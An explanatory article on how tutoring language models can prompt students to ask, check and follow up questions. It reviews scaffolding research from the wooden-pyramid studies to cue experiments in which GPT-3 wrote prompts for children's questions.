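# Tutoring language models designed to make students ask, check and follow up

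## What is a question-asking scaffold in a tutoring model?

A question-asking scaffold, or question scaffold, is any feature of a tutoring model that prompts students to ask questions, check the answers they get, or follow those answers up. A tutoring model is a language model set up to teach. Most students first use a language model as a plain chatbot, which has no teaching instructions and answers what it is asked. The answer usually comes within seconds, and the exchange can end there, with little effort from the student. Oudeyer (2025), in *Generative AI as cultural transmission technology*, put the share of secondary school students using generative AI, for school or outside it, at over 80%.

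A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. Developers then train it further to be helpful, which mostly means answering the user's request. A system prompt is a set of written instructions that the developer places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user, and that shapes every reply. The same model can therefore act as a plain chatbot or as a tutor, depending on its system prompt. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) treats this as the main difference from older rule-based tutoring systems, whose programmers had to write an explicit model of how to teach. A well-known example is the study mode that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in July 2025, which OpenAI described at launch as "powered by custom system instructions". According to Campus Technology's *New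 ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions* (2025), it gives students guiding questions instead of just an answer.

### Scaffolding and fading

Scaffolding is temporary support that lets a learner do what they could not yet do alone. Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976) introduced the term in *The role of tutoring in problem solving* to describe how an adult helps a young child build a pyramid out of wooden blocks. The adult gave more or less help depending on what the child could manage, while the child continued to do the building.

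Fading is the withdrawal of that support as the learner becomes able to do without it. In *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, Pea (2004) traces the term to Collins, Brown and Newman (1989) and includes fading in the definition of scaffolding. Permanent support can be very useful, but Pea calls it distributed intelligence, meaning ability that lies partly in the person and partly in the tools around them. A calculator is an example, since people expect to keep using it after they have learned how.

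Taken strictly, this rules out much of what is called scaffolding in tutoring software. A chatbot that ends every reply with an offer to explain more, all school year, neither fades its support nor adjusts it to what the student can already do. Pea had already complained that the word had become too broad, and the broad use persists. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026), for example, uses "scaffolding" for how much assistance a reply contains. Question scaffolds are scaffolds in this loose sense, and researchers have only begun to study whether they adjust to the student or ever fade. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* reports finding no earlier study of real student conversations that examined whether a tutor's help changes as the student stays stuck.

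### Metacognition and two kinds of help-seeking

Metacognition is observing and directing one's own thinking, including noticing what one does not know. Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity and Metacognition*, divide it into monitoring, which is judging how well one understands, and control, which is acting on that judgement. A student who reads a paragraph about density, realises that it does not explain why ice is less dense than water, and asks about it has done both. According to one influential theory, curiosity starts with noticing such a gap. Some students do not notice it, and others notice it but do not ask.

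Raising a hand is also a way of seeking help, and psychologists distinguish two kinds of help-seeking, following Sharon Nelson-Le Gall. Instrumental help-seeking is asking for just enough help to continue the task oneself, while executive help-seeking is asking for the answer to avoid doing the task. In *Help-Seeking Behavior in Learning* (1985), Nelson-Le Gall argued that earlier research had treated asking for help as a sign of dependence and had overlooked the harm to learners of not asking. *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming* (2025) gives "Can you just give me the answer to this problem?" as a typical executive request to a chatbot. A student seeking instrumental help would ask for a hint or an explanation.

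The wording of a request doesn't always show which kind of help a student wants, though, because Nelson-Le Gall defined the two kinds by what the learner intends. A student who has worked through a problem and then asks for the answer may only want to compare it with their own. Nelson-Le Gall also accepted that some problems call for executive help, but she objected to continued reliance on it, which she thought would hold back independent mastery. The chat format may encourage that reliance. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) argues that the turn order is rigid (the user prompts, the model responds) and that sending one prompt after another may be an easy way to get executive help. Students seem to use models both ways. In a survey of science and engineering students by K. D. Wang and colleagues, cited in *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*,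 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers.

It follows that getting students to ask more is not a sufficient aim. "What's the answer to number four?" is a student's question too.

### Asking, checking and following up

A question scaffold can target any of three acts. Asking means forming a question and putting it to the model. Checking means judging whether the answer is right and whether it addresses the question. Following up means asking another question because the answer fell short or raised something new.

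Researchers can measure these acts separately. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) did so in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, a study of 116 students aged about 13 to 15 in a French middle school. Each student worked through six science problems and could use a language model. Every problem came with a suggested prompt, but half of the prompts left out information the model needed for a good answer. Nobody told the students this. For each problem, the researchers recorded whether the student used the suggested prompt or wrote a different one, judged the model's reply correct, and asked anything further.

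The 40 students who had not attended a workshop on using language models are the better guide to ordinary behaviour. They accepted about two thirds of the deficient prompts, and after accepting one, they asked a follow-up question only 28% of the time. The researchers did not collect the conversations, to protect the students' privacy, so the quality of these follow-ups is unknown. *Investigating Middle School Students’ Question-Asking and Answer-Evaluation Skills When Using ChatGPT* (Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with the same kind of task, had consistent results. Its students had ChatGPT available throughout but reached deep and accurate explanations in only about half of the tasks.

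A design can help students with one act, such as following up, and do nothing for another, such as asking, or even hinder it. Suppose an interface shows three ready-made follow-up questions under each answer. Students will probably click on them, and the number of follow-ups will rise, but the students won't have come up with the questions themselves.

### Three replies to one question

Suppose a 14-year-old types "why does ice float?" A plain chatbot might reply, "Ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water. When water freezes, its molecules lock into an open pattern that takes up about 9% more room, so a piece of ice weighs less than the same volume of water." This is correct and often enough, but the student only has to read it. A curious or careful student may wonder why the molecules spread out or look up "dense", but nothing in the reply prompts them to.

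A Socratic tutor is a model that guides mainly through questions and holds back the solution. It might reply, "Think of a full bottle of water that someone leaves in the freezer. What happens to the bottle, and what does that tell you about the space ice takes up?" The student then has to remember or imagine a cracked bottle, infer that water expands as it freezes, and connect the expansion with floating. This makes the student reason about the physics, but along a path the model has chosen, and the student has not had to form a question since the first message. A student who has never seen a frozen bottle may get stuck.

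The model could also give part of the answer and prompt the student to ask about the rest: "Ice floats because a piece of ice weighs less than the same volume of water. But a lump of solid candle wax sinks in melted wax. What does that make you want to ask?" The wax is a cue, which is a word, fact or question starter that helps a student notice a gap and form a question about it. The reply explains why ice floats but not why it is lighter than water. The student still has to notice that water and wax behave differently and put the puzzle into words, perhaps as "why does water get bigger when it freezes if wax doesn't?" That would be a divergent question, one whose answer goes beyond the material at hand. Many 14-year-olds would type "idk" instead, and a good design has to allow for that.

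None of these replies includes a check for the student to do. The model could add one by suggesting that the student mark the water level on a half-full plastic bottle, freeze it upright, and see whether the ice is higher than the mark.

### Tutor questions and student questions

A tutor question is one that the model asks the student, and a student question is one that the student forms and asks the model. The questions about the bottle and the wax are both tutor questions. The bottle question calls for an answer, but the only good response to the wax question is a student question.

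Designers who want to stop a model from handing over solutions mostly have the tutor ask questions. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) describes the common fix as instructing the model to withhold answers and respond with hints or Socratic questions. In one design it considers, the tutor steps in after each mistake, so a student could finish a session without having to think of a question. It also reports that only 14.5% of students' messages to Khanmigo, the tutoring model of the education non-profit Khan Academy, contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The share containing a mathematical question is therefore at most 14.5%.

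A tutor's questions can prompt students to ask their own, and good teachers rely on this. Desvaux and colleagues open with an illustrative classroom scene in which a teacher puts an ice cube on a plate and asks what will happen if it stays there all morning. The pupils make predictions, then start asking what would happen if they added salt and whether sugar melts too. The teacher then lets them design experiments around their questions. A model that adds a question to the end of an explanation does much less than this teacher.

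*Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) examined how students responded to an assistant's questions in three university computing courses. Students ignored around 70% of the questions in the two more advanced courses and answered around 46% in the introductory one. The researchers rated the questions in 100 conversations from each course in which the assistant had asked something, using a six-level scale that runs from recalling facts to creating something new. Students' questions were at about the same level before and after the assistant's question. The study did not compare these with similar conversations in which the assistant asked nothing, so this is weak evidence of no effect. The assistant typically asked students to apply a concept, which was at or below the level of what they had asked unprompted, so more demanding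 questions might have had more effect.

The same study describes most of the assistant's replies as instructional text in a Socratic style, yet in only about 11% of the conversations did a reply end with a question for the student. Readers of research on these tutors can therefore learn little from the label "Socratic" and have to check what the student had to do.

This matters most for trials that compare test scores. If students with a Socratic tutor outscore students with a plain chatbot, the trial has shown that answering the tutor's questions helps them learn the material, which may be what a school wants. But test scores don't measure whether students ask more or better questions. Researchers have to collect and rate the students' questions for that, preferably in a setting where the tutor is no longer prompting. Likewise, a class that asks more searching questions about ice has not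 necessarily learned more about density.

### The 2023 proposal

*Generative AI in the Classroom* (Abdelghani, Sauzéon and Oudeyer, 2023) made an early argument for building tutoring models around the student's own activity. It argues that language models lack a "pedagogical stance". Developers design them to answer easily and conveniently, without asking the user for effort or attending to what the user learns. The paper warns that students who get information without effort may credit their success to the tool and lose the motivation to investigate for themselves. It also warns that students get little occasion to judge a model's answers, because the model sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong, and that steady affirmation may lead them to overrate their own knowledge and stop asking questions. Users can also easily sway a model's behaviour, the paper adds, so a student could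 push even a well-meant tutor off its teaching method, on purpose or by accident.

They named three places to act:

- **Training the model.** Developers could train on more educational material and recruit teachers among the people whose ratings of replies steer the model's behaviour. As things stood, the authors wrote, those raters came from varied backgrounds and it was unclear what teaching aim, if any, their ratings carried.
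- **Designing the activity.** Educators and software designers could decide which kinds of exchange a student may have with the model and how far the student can redirect it. A tutor's system prompt belongs here, and so does the reply about the wax.
- **Preparing the student.** Schools could teach how models work and fail and how to write a clear prompt, together with metacognitive skills.

The paper focuses mostly on preparing the student, and it does not treat lessons about AI as enough. It cites a study in which teaching people how to prompt raised their trust in the system. That might be a good result, or it might mean that students now believed any answer as long as they had phrased the request properly.

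*Generative AI in the Classroom*, posted online on 4 October 2023 and revised on 10 November, was a position paper without an experiment. It relied on earlier research, some of it the authors' own, including a study in which hints from the language model GPT-3 helped children ask more divergent questions. They knew of no study that had tried metacognitive prompting with generative AI. EvidenceB, a teaching software company, partly funded the work, and Oudeyer was a scientific consultant there. The complaint also describes the models of 2023. Study modes are now available, so whether a chatbot lacks a teaching stance depends partly on which setting the student picks, though most people still open the plain chatbot first. All three authors later took part in the workshop study by Clerc and colleagues, a classroom test of preparing the student. Even so, Desvaux and colleagues, again including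 all three, wrote in 2026 that the research on how language models affect curiosity in schools "remains thin" and that their own recommendations still needed testing.

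## What did scaffolding research find before chatbots?

Most of the evidence behind question scaffolds is older than language models. It comes from studies of adults helping small children, students tutoring other students, and software whose hints were all written in advance.

### Help with a wooden pyramid

In the pyramid study, Wood, Bruner and Ross observed one tutor working with 30 children aged three to five, one at a time. The toy was a pyramid of 21 blocks. Each level has four blocks, with a single block on top, but any peg fits any hole, so a child can put the blocks together wrongly in many ways (Wood, 1986, *Aspects of teaching and learning*). The tutor first tried telling a child what to do, and showed the child only when telling had failed.

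The younger children needed much more help. The five-year-olds joined more than 75% of their pairs of blocks unassisted, the four-year-olds about half, and the three-year-olds about 10%. Telling the children what to do succeeded 18% of the time with the three-year-olds and 57% with the five-year-olds, while showing them succeeded 40% and 80% of the time. The youngest children also rejected many of the tutor's suggestions, so she had to spend much of her effort keeping them interested in the pyramid.

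From these sessions the authors drew six functions of support, which Stone (1998) lists in *The Metaphor of Scaffolding*:

- recruitment, or getting the child interested in the task
- reduction in degrees of freedom, or simplifying the task so that the child has fewer choices to make at once
- direction maintenance, or keeping the child working towards the goal
- marking critical features, or pointing out where the child's construction differs from the right one
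- frustration control, or making mistakes less upsetting
- demonstration, or showing an idealised version of a step

All six scaffolding functions are things the tutor does. The list does not include the child's own questions, and the tutor chooses the goal before the session starts. Wood, Bruner and Ross also held that a child has to recognise a solution before being able to produce it. That condition is easy to meet with blocks. Wood reports that three-year-olds almost never took apart a construction that looked like the model. A student who asks why ice floats has no model to compare the answer with, so the idea applies less well to asking questions than to building. The study described good tutoring but had no comparison group, so it did not test whether the tutoring worked.

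### More help after failure, less after success

Two years later, a study tested the rule of contingent help, which many designers have since borrowed. Wood ranks a tutor's help on five levels of control, from a general prompt ("Now you make something") through naming, pointing out and preparing the right blocks to a full demonstration. A tutor who follows the rule moves up the scale as soon as the child fails and down after the child succeeds. In an earlier study of mothers teaching their four-year-olds, the children of mothers who kept to this rule could do more of the pyramid alone afterwards. But those mothers may have differed in other ways, or their children may have been easier to teach.

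Wood, Wood and Middleton (1978) ran an experiment with 32 three-year-olds in four groups of eight. The first group received contingent help, meaning the tutor adjusted her help to how each child was doing. She only demonstrated to the second group and only gave verbal instructions to the third. With the fourth, she alternated between demonstration and verbal instruction regardless of what the child did. The contingent group did best when the children later worked alone. Stone points out that nobody measured what the children could do beforehand, so the result is ambiguous with groups this small.

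In *What it takes to tutor*, Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 285 three-year-olds, having registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Their tutors followed the instructions 68.9% of the time, close to the original tutor's 70%. Contingent help made no difference to how well the children built the pyramid alone. According to Hendrick, in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, the other three groups scored much as they had in 1978. The outlier was the original contingent group, whose eight children had made far more attempts than anyone in the replication, possibly just because they were keener.

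This is strong evidence against a large benefit from the rule, at least for three-year-olds and this toy. It is weaker evidence about scaffolding in general, because no group went without instruction. Smit told Utrecht University, for its article *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, that scaffolding "doesn't work as well as was believed" and depends on timing and dosage in ways the simple rule doesn't account for. Older children may also respond differently. Stone describes an experiment by Day and Cordon (1993) in which 64 third graders learned how a balance scale works. Those given adjusted help learned faster and retained more.

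Wood came to doubt that the 1978 rule was enough. In his 2002 talk *The Why?*, he called holding back a fundamental problem in teaching, because a tutor who suggests a step feels an urge to carry it out and has to resist long enough to see whether the learner can. He admired a six-year-old girl who showed a boy how to count on from a ten-pence piece, handed him the coin and waited. A tutoring model that gives a slightly bigger hint after every wrong answer follows the 1978 rule, but a wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the student would have found the right one with another minute.

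### Counting questions

*Question Asking During Tutoring* (Graesser and Person, 1994) counted the questions learners asked, which none of the work above did. It began by collecting earlier counts from classrooms in several countries. In a typical hour of class, the students together asked about three questions, while the teacher asked 69. An average class had nearly 27 students, so each student asked an average of 0.11 questions per hour.

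They then recorded two sets of tutoring sessions, each session lasting about an hour. In one set, graduate students tutored 27 undergraduates taking a research methods course. In the other, high school students tutored 13 seventh graders struggling with algebra. The undergraduates asked an average of 21.1 questions per session and the seventh graders 32.2, so a student asked roughly 240 times as many questions per hour as in class. Much of that increase comes from not sharing the teacher with classmates. The total number of student questions per hour of teaching was about nine times as high as in class. The tutors still asked 80% of all the questions.

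Graesser and Person give three reasons why students ask so little in class. They fail to notice what they don't know, they fear looking ignorant, and they have seldom seen good questions. Private tutoring mainly removes the fear. The other two obstacles still showed in the transcripts, where 92% of the students' questions asked only for knowledge such as terms, facts and general principles, and 8% required interpreting, applying or evaluating something. About 29% of the questions tried to fill a gap in the student's knowledge. Most of the rest checked an existing belief, as in "Doesn't a factorial design have two independent variables?", which is shallow but still a way for students to monitor their own understanding.

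Questions that call for reasoning (why, how, what if) made up 17% of the tutors' questions and 31% of the students'. Another 35% of the tutors' questions were of the type "Do you understand?", like a chatbot's "Does that make sense?" at the end of an explanation. *Inferring what the student knows in one-to-one tutoring* (Person, Graesser and colleagues, 1994) found that the answers to these questions were very misleading. Students say yes to be polite, or because they don't realize that they don't understand.

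Graesser and Person compared the undergraduates' questions with their exam scores. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. In the first half of the course, students who asked more questions had lower scores (−0.56), presumably because they had more to ask about. In the second half, the number of questions was barely related to scores (−0.12), but students who asked a larger share of reasoning questions had higher scores (0.47). Graesser and Person suggest that good students had learned to use a tutor by then, but add that the topics had also changed, which could explain the shift equally well. The study had 27 students and was not an experiment, so it cannot show that better questions raised scores. Person and colleagues found that the quality of a student's questions was only a marginal sign of understanding, and a poorer one than the quality of the student's answers.

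The article also mentions a program called Point and Query, in which students learned about woodwind instruments by clicking on part of a picture and then choosing a question from a menu. They asked about 135 questions an hour, and the rate was much the same whether they were supposed to learn how the instruments worked or only surface facts. Menus evidently can get students to ask many questions, but the students don't come up with those questions themselves.

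### When the teacher asks

Wood's 1986 chapter says of teachers, "The more they question, the less children say." Pupils whose teachers asked many questions gave shorter answers, volunteered fewer ideas and, in at least some settings, asked fewer questions themselves. He cites studies ranging from preschool classes to deaf children and children learning English as a second language. The pattern appeared both in ordinary lessons and in experiments in which teachers deliberately changed how they talked, so it is unlikely that teachers were merely asking quiet children more questions.

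Harder questions drew more thoughtful answers, but the children still added little of their own. In a small study by Wood and Wood (1983), children contributed more when the teacher offered an opinion or a speculation and left room for a reply. Children as young as four speculated back. In studies of pauses, waiting three seconds after a question instead of one also helped.

This seems to conflict with another old finding. Education Northwest's *School Improvement Research Series* concludes from a review of classroom studies that lessons in which the teacher asks questions produce larger gains in achievement than lessons without them. The two findings can both be true, because a teacher's questions make pupils retrieve and apply what they have learned but also take up turns in which a pupil might have asked something. A Socratic tutoring model could therefore raise test scores while reducing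 the number of questions students ask. The reply about candle wax in the previous section is closer to what Wood recommends, since it states a puzzling fact and lets the student decide what to say next.

### Teaching students to ask

The older research most relevant to question scaffolds shows that students can learn to ask better questions. Alison King gave students generic question stems to complete with material from the lesson, such as "How are … and … alike?", "What would happen if …?" and "How does … tie in with what we learned before?" Students then put their questions to a classmate, who had to explain the answer. A stem supplies the form of a question but leaves the content to the student, so someone who has read about ice still has to decide what to compare it with.

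In *Guiding Knowledge Construction in the Classroom* (1994), King compared two versions of this method among fourth and fifth graders who studied science in pairs. Some pairs had question stems that connected ideas within the lesson. Others also had stems that linked the lesson to what they already knew. A control group learned to give explanations but received no training in questions. The pairs with both kinds of stem built the most complex accounts of the material, and the test results also favoured questions that drew on prior knowledge. All the groups had practised explaining, which suggests that the questions made the difference. But each student both asked and answered, so the benefit may have come largely from having to explain things to a partner.

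Palincsar and Brown (1984) made asking questions part of a longer routine called reciprocal teaching. They worked with seventh graders who could read the words of a text well enough but understood little of it. An adult and a small group of students read a passage in sections and took turns leading the discussion. Whoever led had to ask a question about the section, summarise it, clear up anything confusing and predict what would come next. The adult modelled all four activities at first, then handed over more of the work as the students improved. This is scaffolding in the strict sense, because the adult's support fades, and it supports the students' own questioning. The students' comprehension improved considerably, including on texts they read outside the sessions. Because they practised all four activities together, the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from asking questions.

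*Teaching Students to Generate Questions* (Rosenshine, Meister and Chapman, 1996) reviewed experiments in which students learned to ask questions about what they read. On comprehension tests the experimenters wrote themselves, the median effect was 0.86 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to the 81st percentile of the untrained group. On standardised tests it was 0.36, or the 64th percentile. Reciprocal teaching and more conventional skills lessons did about equally well.

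The gap between the two figures matters for predicting what a tutoring model will achieve. All the tests used new passages, so the trained students were not just remembering texts from their lessons. But experimenters who teach students to ask about main ideas tend to write tests about main ideas. Scores on standardised tests also depend on vocabulary and general knowledge, which a few weeks of practice at asking questions will not change much. The larger figure is probably closer to the effect on the skill itself, and the smaller one closer to what a school would see in its results. An effect of 0.36 on a standardised reading test is still substantial for an inexpensive classroom method.

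These programmes involved a good deal of teaching. Rosenshine's *Converging Findings on Classroom Instruction* recommends giving students procedural prompts, such as King's stems, modelling how to use them, and then giving students extensive practice. Displaying the stems beside a chat window would provide the prompts but not the modelling or practice.

### Scaffolds in software

*Synthesizing Results From Empirical Research on Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (Belland, Walker and colleagues, 2017) combined 144 experiments on software that supported students while they worked on open-ended problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The learners ranged from primary school pupils to adults. On average, the scaffolds raised learning by 0.46 standard deviations.

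The effect was about the same whether or not the software changed its support over time, and regardless of the rule it used to change it. This agrees with the failed replication of the pyramid experiment and raises doubts about the strict definition of scaffolding. Fading may still be useful, because the review compares different experiments, and software that faded its support may have differed in other respects. The review also measured how much students had learned, and a student can learn the material well but still depend on prompts to ask about it.

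In *The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring, Intelligent Tutoring Systems, and Other Tutoring Systems*, VanLehn (2011) compared tutoring software with human tutors. Many researchers then believed that a human tutor improved results by 2 standard deviations over the same lessons without tutoring, but VanLehn found an improvement of 0.79. Software that responded to each step of a student's solution reached 0.76, while software that only marked final answers reached 0.31. It therefore seems to matter that the tutor responds while the student is still working. The programs most like today's Socratic tutors discussed the reasoning within each step, often in typed dialogue. This finer detail brought no further benefit, with an average of 0.40, though from fewer studies.

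VanLehn also considered whether human tutoring works because students can take the initiative and ask about whatever they like. He thought this was a poor explanation because transcripts showed that students rarely did. The benefits of tutoring in his review therefore come mainly from good feedback and hints, and the review doesn't show what would happen if a tutor got students to ask more.

### Ranking what the student does

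Chi and Wylie (2014) proposed a way of comparing all these activities in *The ICAP Framework*. ICAP sorts what students visibly do into four modes, and predicts that they learn more in each mode than in the one before:

| Mode | What the student does | Example with the question about ice |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Receives information | Reads the explanation |
| Active | Handles the material without adding to it | Highlights "less dense", or clicks on a suggested question |
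| Constructive | Produces something that goes beyond the material | Explains the floating in their own words, or asks why wax behaves differently |
| Interactive | Builds on a partner's ideas while the partner does the same | Works out with a classmate why a frozen bottle cracks |

The ranking gives a reason to prefer questions that students write themselves to questions on a menu, but not to prefer student questions to tutor questions. A student who reasons through a tutor's question about the frozen bottle is being constructive, and so is one who comes up with a question about wax. An exchange of messages is interactive only if both partners contribute ideas and respond to each other's, so a student who types "ok, next" to a Socratic tutor is not in the interactive mode and is hardly even active.

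In *Questioning central assumptions of the ICAP framework*, Thurn and colleagues (2023) object to inferring thought from behaviour, since students can question a text closely while sitting still or fill in King's stems mechanically. They also doubt that one ranking of modes holds for every learner and goal. A beginner may learn more from studying a worked example than from trying to construct something. Chi and Wylie's ranking remains a useful guide to what an activity prompts students to do, but a log of student questions isn't enough to establish that the students were thinking.

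### From people to chatbots

Work by King and by Palincsar and Brown, along with the review by Rosenshine and colleagues, supports the claim that students can learn to ask questions and that this improves their reading comprehension. Graesser and Person's counts describe what happens without training. The pyramid studies and the two software reviews cover help that the tutor supplies, including the tutor's questions. They give good reason to expect that a well-designed tutor will help students learn a subject, but almost no reason to expect that it will make them more inquisitive.

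Some of the conditions in the studies of student questioning are missing when a student uses a chatbot. King's students put their questions to a classmate who didn't know the answer either and had to work it out. A language model answers even a half-formed question fluently and at once, which removes some of the pressure to ask precisely. In reciprocal teaching, the group waited for someone to ask, and an adult could see who looked puzzled. A student alone with a chatbot can skip the prompt, as students learned to game earlier tutoring software by clicking through its hints.

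Two other differences should lead students to ask a chatbot more questions. Nobody else sees a foolish question, so the fear of looking ignorant should weaken further, and the model can answer follow-ups at any hour, as often as the student likes. But Graesser and Person's undergraduates already had a patient tutor to themselves, and they still asked only for basic knowledge in nine in ten of their questions.

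## How can a model get students to ask better questions?

Asking "Do you have any questions?" rarely gets much response, because students often don't know what they are missing. Most question scaffolds therefore begin by showing the student a gap in their knowledge, an idea that comes from the behavioural economist George Loewenstein.

### Curiosity as an information gap

Loewenstein proposed in 1994 that people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. The gap feels unpleasant, so they look for the missing information. A cue therefore works by drawing attention to a gap they haven't noticed.

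The gap also has to be a manageable size. Desvaux and colleagues describe an experiment by Kang and colleagues in which people were least curious when they had no idea of the answer and when they were very sure of it. In a more recent theory, Erdemli and colleagues propose that people become anxious and avoid a subject when a gap matters to them but seems impossible to close.

Telling a 14-year-old who has just learned why ice floats that solid wax sinks in melted wax exposes a gap of about the right size in their knowledge, because they know enough about wax and ice to say what is odd. Telling them that hydrogen bonds hold the molecules of ice in a tetrahedral lattice would also expose a gap, but most students that age could ask little about it except what the words mean.

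*Generative AI in the Classroom* warned that students who overrate their own knowledge may stop asking questions. According to the theory, this is because they no longer feel a gap in what they know. Desvaux and colleagues develop this argument, but much of their support comes from research on search engines and on how students manage their own learning.

### One exchange, step by step

The main experiments with cues all used versions of the same exercise. Abdelghani, Oudeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Conversational agents for fostering curiosity-driven learning in children*, built theirs into a program called Kids Ask. With a text about Louis Pasteur, it went like this:

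1. The child reads a text of about 110 words, or listens to it.
2. The program offers a question starter, such as "What difference".
3. The program offers a cue, which is a statement that answers a possible question about the topic but does not appear in the text. One example is "The vaccine prevents the disease, the medication treats it".
4. The child works out a question that the statement would answer and types it, perhaps "What is the difference between vaccines and medication?"
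5. The program comments on the quality of the question.

Kids Ask left out the fifth step. Its developers had scripted every line in advance, so the program moved on no matter what the child typed. A language model could also do that step, for example by telling the child that the question goes beyond the text and asking for another one that starts with "why".

The exercise is practice rather than real inquiry, because the child already has the answer by the fourth step. It gets children used to the idea that a text leaves things out, and to turning what is missing into a question. The statement helps them notice the gap, and the starter helps them word the question.

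### The first experiment

Alaimi, Law and colleagues (2020), in *Pedagogical Agents for Fostering Question-Asking Skills in Children*, tested the exercise with 95 French fifth graders aged 10 to 12. They analysed the results of 72 and excluded the rest, mainly for missing a session or typing unusable questions. In the main session, each child read six short articles. Three times per article, the child chose one of three cues and wrote the question that cue answered.

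For 34 of the children, two of the three cues were facts missing from the article, and the program suggested question starters to match. For example, an article about scientists who spent nearly a year in a sealed dome to prepare for Mars came with the cue "Using powerful spaceships". For the other 38 children, two of the three cues came straight from the article, such as "6 scientists". A question counted as divergent if the child had chosen a cue that wasn't in the article and asked a question that the cue correctly answered.

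In the group with mostly divergent cues, 61% of the questions were divergent, compared with 6% in the other group. The mix of cues on each menu explains much of this difference. A child who picked cues at random would have chosen a divergent one about 67% of the time in the first group and 33% in the second. So the children with mostly divergent cues chose them slightly less often than chance, and the others avoided the single divergent cue they had. The experiment shows that a program can steer which questions children practise, but not that cues make children prefer questions that go beyond the text.

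The children did a shorter version of the exercise before and after the main session, with one cue of each kind and no starters. They wrote an average of 2.25 divergent questions out of nine beforehand and 3.14 afterwards, and both groups improved about equally. In a one-minute test without any cues, the average number of questions rose from 6.8 to 9.0, again with no difference between the groups. Practice at asking any sort of question may therefore have been enough to produce these gains. The children may also have just got used to the task, since there was no comparison group that skipped the exercise.

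### Adding independent exploration

Abdelghani and colleagues made a cleaner comparison. They recruited 57 children aged 9 to 10½ from two French primary schools and had usable data from 51. During training, 26 children got only a question starter, while 25 got the starter and an answer to work back from. Each child wrote 18 questions. This time, the researchers counted any question about the text as divergent if the text did not state the answer, whether or not the child had used the cue. Divergent questions made up a clearly larger share of those asked by the children with answer cues.

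The next session had no cues. The children could watch three short educational videos, and typing a question about one they had just watched unlocked another, up to six more. They could stop at any time after opening three. Those who had trained with answer cues explored for about 27 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for the rest, a difference of 0.68 standard deviations. Only they improved on a quiz about the topic, but this may be because they saw more videos, so the quiz results don't show that asking questions itself helped them learn.

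The children who had trained with answer cues still asked more divergent questions in this session than the starter-only group. The authors also conclude that these children maintained their performance better without the cues, because only the starter-only group declined significantly. But the two declines did not differ significantly, so both groups may have dropped by a similar amount. The answer-cue group's lead was measured over only a few days, since all four sessions took place within a week.

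This is the most encouraging result from the cue experiments, but it seems to conflict with the equal gains that Alaimi and colleagues found. The results may differ because both of Alaimi's groups practised working back from an answer, whereas Abdelghani's starter-only group did not. If so, that practice may matter more than whether the answers come from outside the text, but nobody has tested this directly.

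### Cues written by a language model

People had to write the cues for each text by hand, which is slow and expensive. *GPT-3-driven pedagogical agents for training children's curious question-asking skills* (2022) instead used GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, to write them. The researchers described the task to the model in ordinary language, then compared three kinds of cue in a study of 75 children aged nine and ten.

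One group had closed cues written by people, another had closed cues from GPT-3, and the third had open cues from GPT-3. A closed cue leads to one particular question, while an open cue leaves room for several. With a text about ice, "it makes them burst" would be a closed cue for a question about frozen pipes, and "frozen pipes" alone would be an open one.

Children given closed cues written by GPT-3 asked divergent questions about as well as those given hand-written ones, and children given open cues did better. The first result suggests that teachers could have a model write cues for any text. But the study had only 75 children in three groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

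The advantage of open cues is less certain. Compared with GPT-3's closed cues, it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the comparison had a power of 0.45, so a study like this would miss a real difference of that size more often than not. The finding does fit Loewenstein's theory, because an open cue doesn't give away the answer, so the child still has something to find out.

GPT-3 is several generations old, and current models should be able to write plausible cues easily. Yet in their 2026 review, Desvaux and colleagues still rely on the GPT-3 study for the claim that machine-written cues work as well as those by experts. They hope that newer models will use the conversation to work out what each student has mastered and adjust the size of the gap to match, but this still needs a trial. Adjusting the gap would matter more than improving the wording of the cues, since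 a gap that one child finds manageable may be trivial or hopeless for another.

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Hélène Sauzéon worked on all three cue experiments. The children were similar in age, the groups were small, and EvidenceB paid for part of the 2022 research. After the failed replication of the pyramid experiment, a larger study by another team would be more useful than another variation on the cues.

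### A model that seems curious

A model can also set an example by acting curious. Desvaux and colleagues describe an experiment by Gordon and colleagues in which children did a reading task with a robot. When the robot acted curious, by making guesses and suggesting new things to explore, the children explored more freely and were more willing to choose things they were unsure of. But they did not learn significantly more.

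*What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) studies people's everyday conversations with language models and distinguishes questions in which the model shows curiosity from generic ones. Users engaged more fully after a curious question and showed more curiosity themselves.

This is some of the little direct evidence that a tutor's question can lead to user curiosity. But it shows only an association, and people who are already absorbed in a topic probably give a model more to ask about. They were also not necessarily students. A fairly simple trial could settle this by giving half of a class a model that asks curious questions and counting the questions students in each half ask.

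### Suggested questions and question stems

A tutoring model can show suggested follow-up questions under an answer, as many chatbots do. These suggestions are the easiest question scaffold to build and use, but also the most likely to replace the student's own thinking.

No published trial seems to have tested whether such suggestions lead students to ask better questions of their own. The indirect evidence is mostly unfavourable. Alaimi and colleagues cite a study in which university students who wrote their own questions about a lecture did better on comprehension tests than students who used someone else's. In their own experiment, children who could choose between cues tended to take the easier ones. Learners in *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025) similarly preferred hints that made the answer easier to find over hints that encouraged reflection,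 even though the system was designed not to give full solutions.

Students who have seldom seen a good question need examples. In reciprocal teaching, the adult asked the first questions and the students took over later. Suggested questions could work the same way if the model offered fewer of them as the student practiced, or showed them only after the student had tried to write one. A permanent row of question buttons would be more like the menus in Point and Query.

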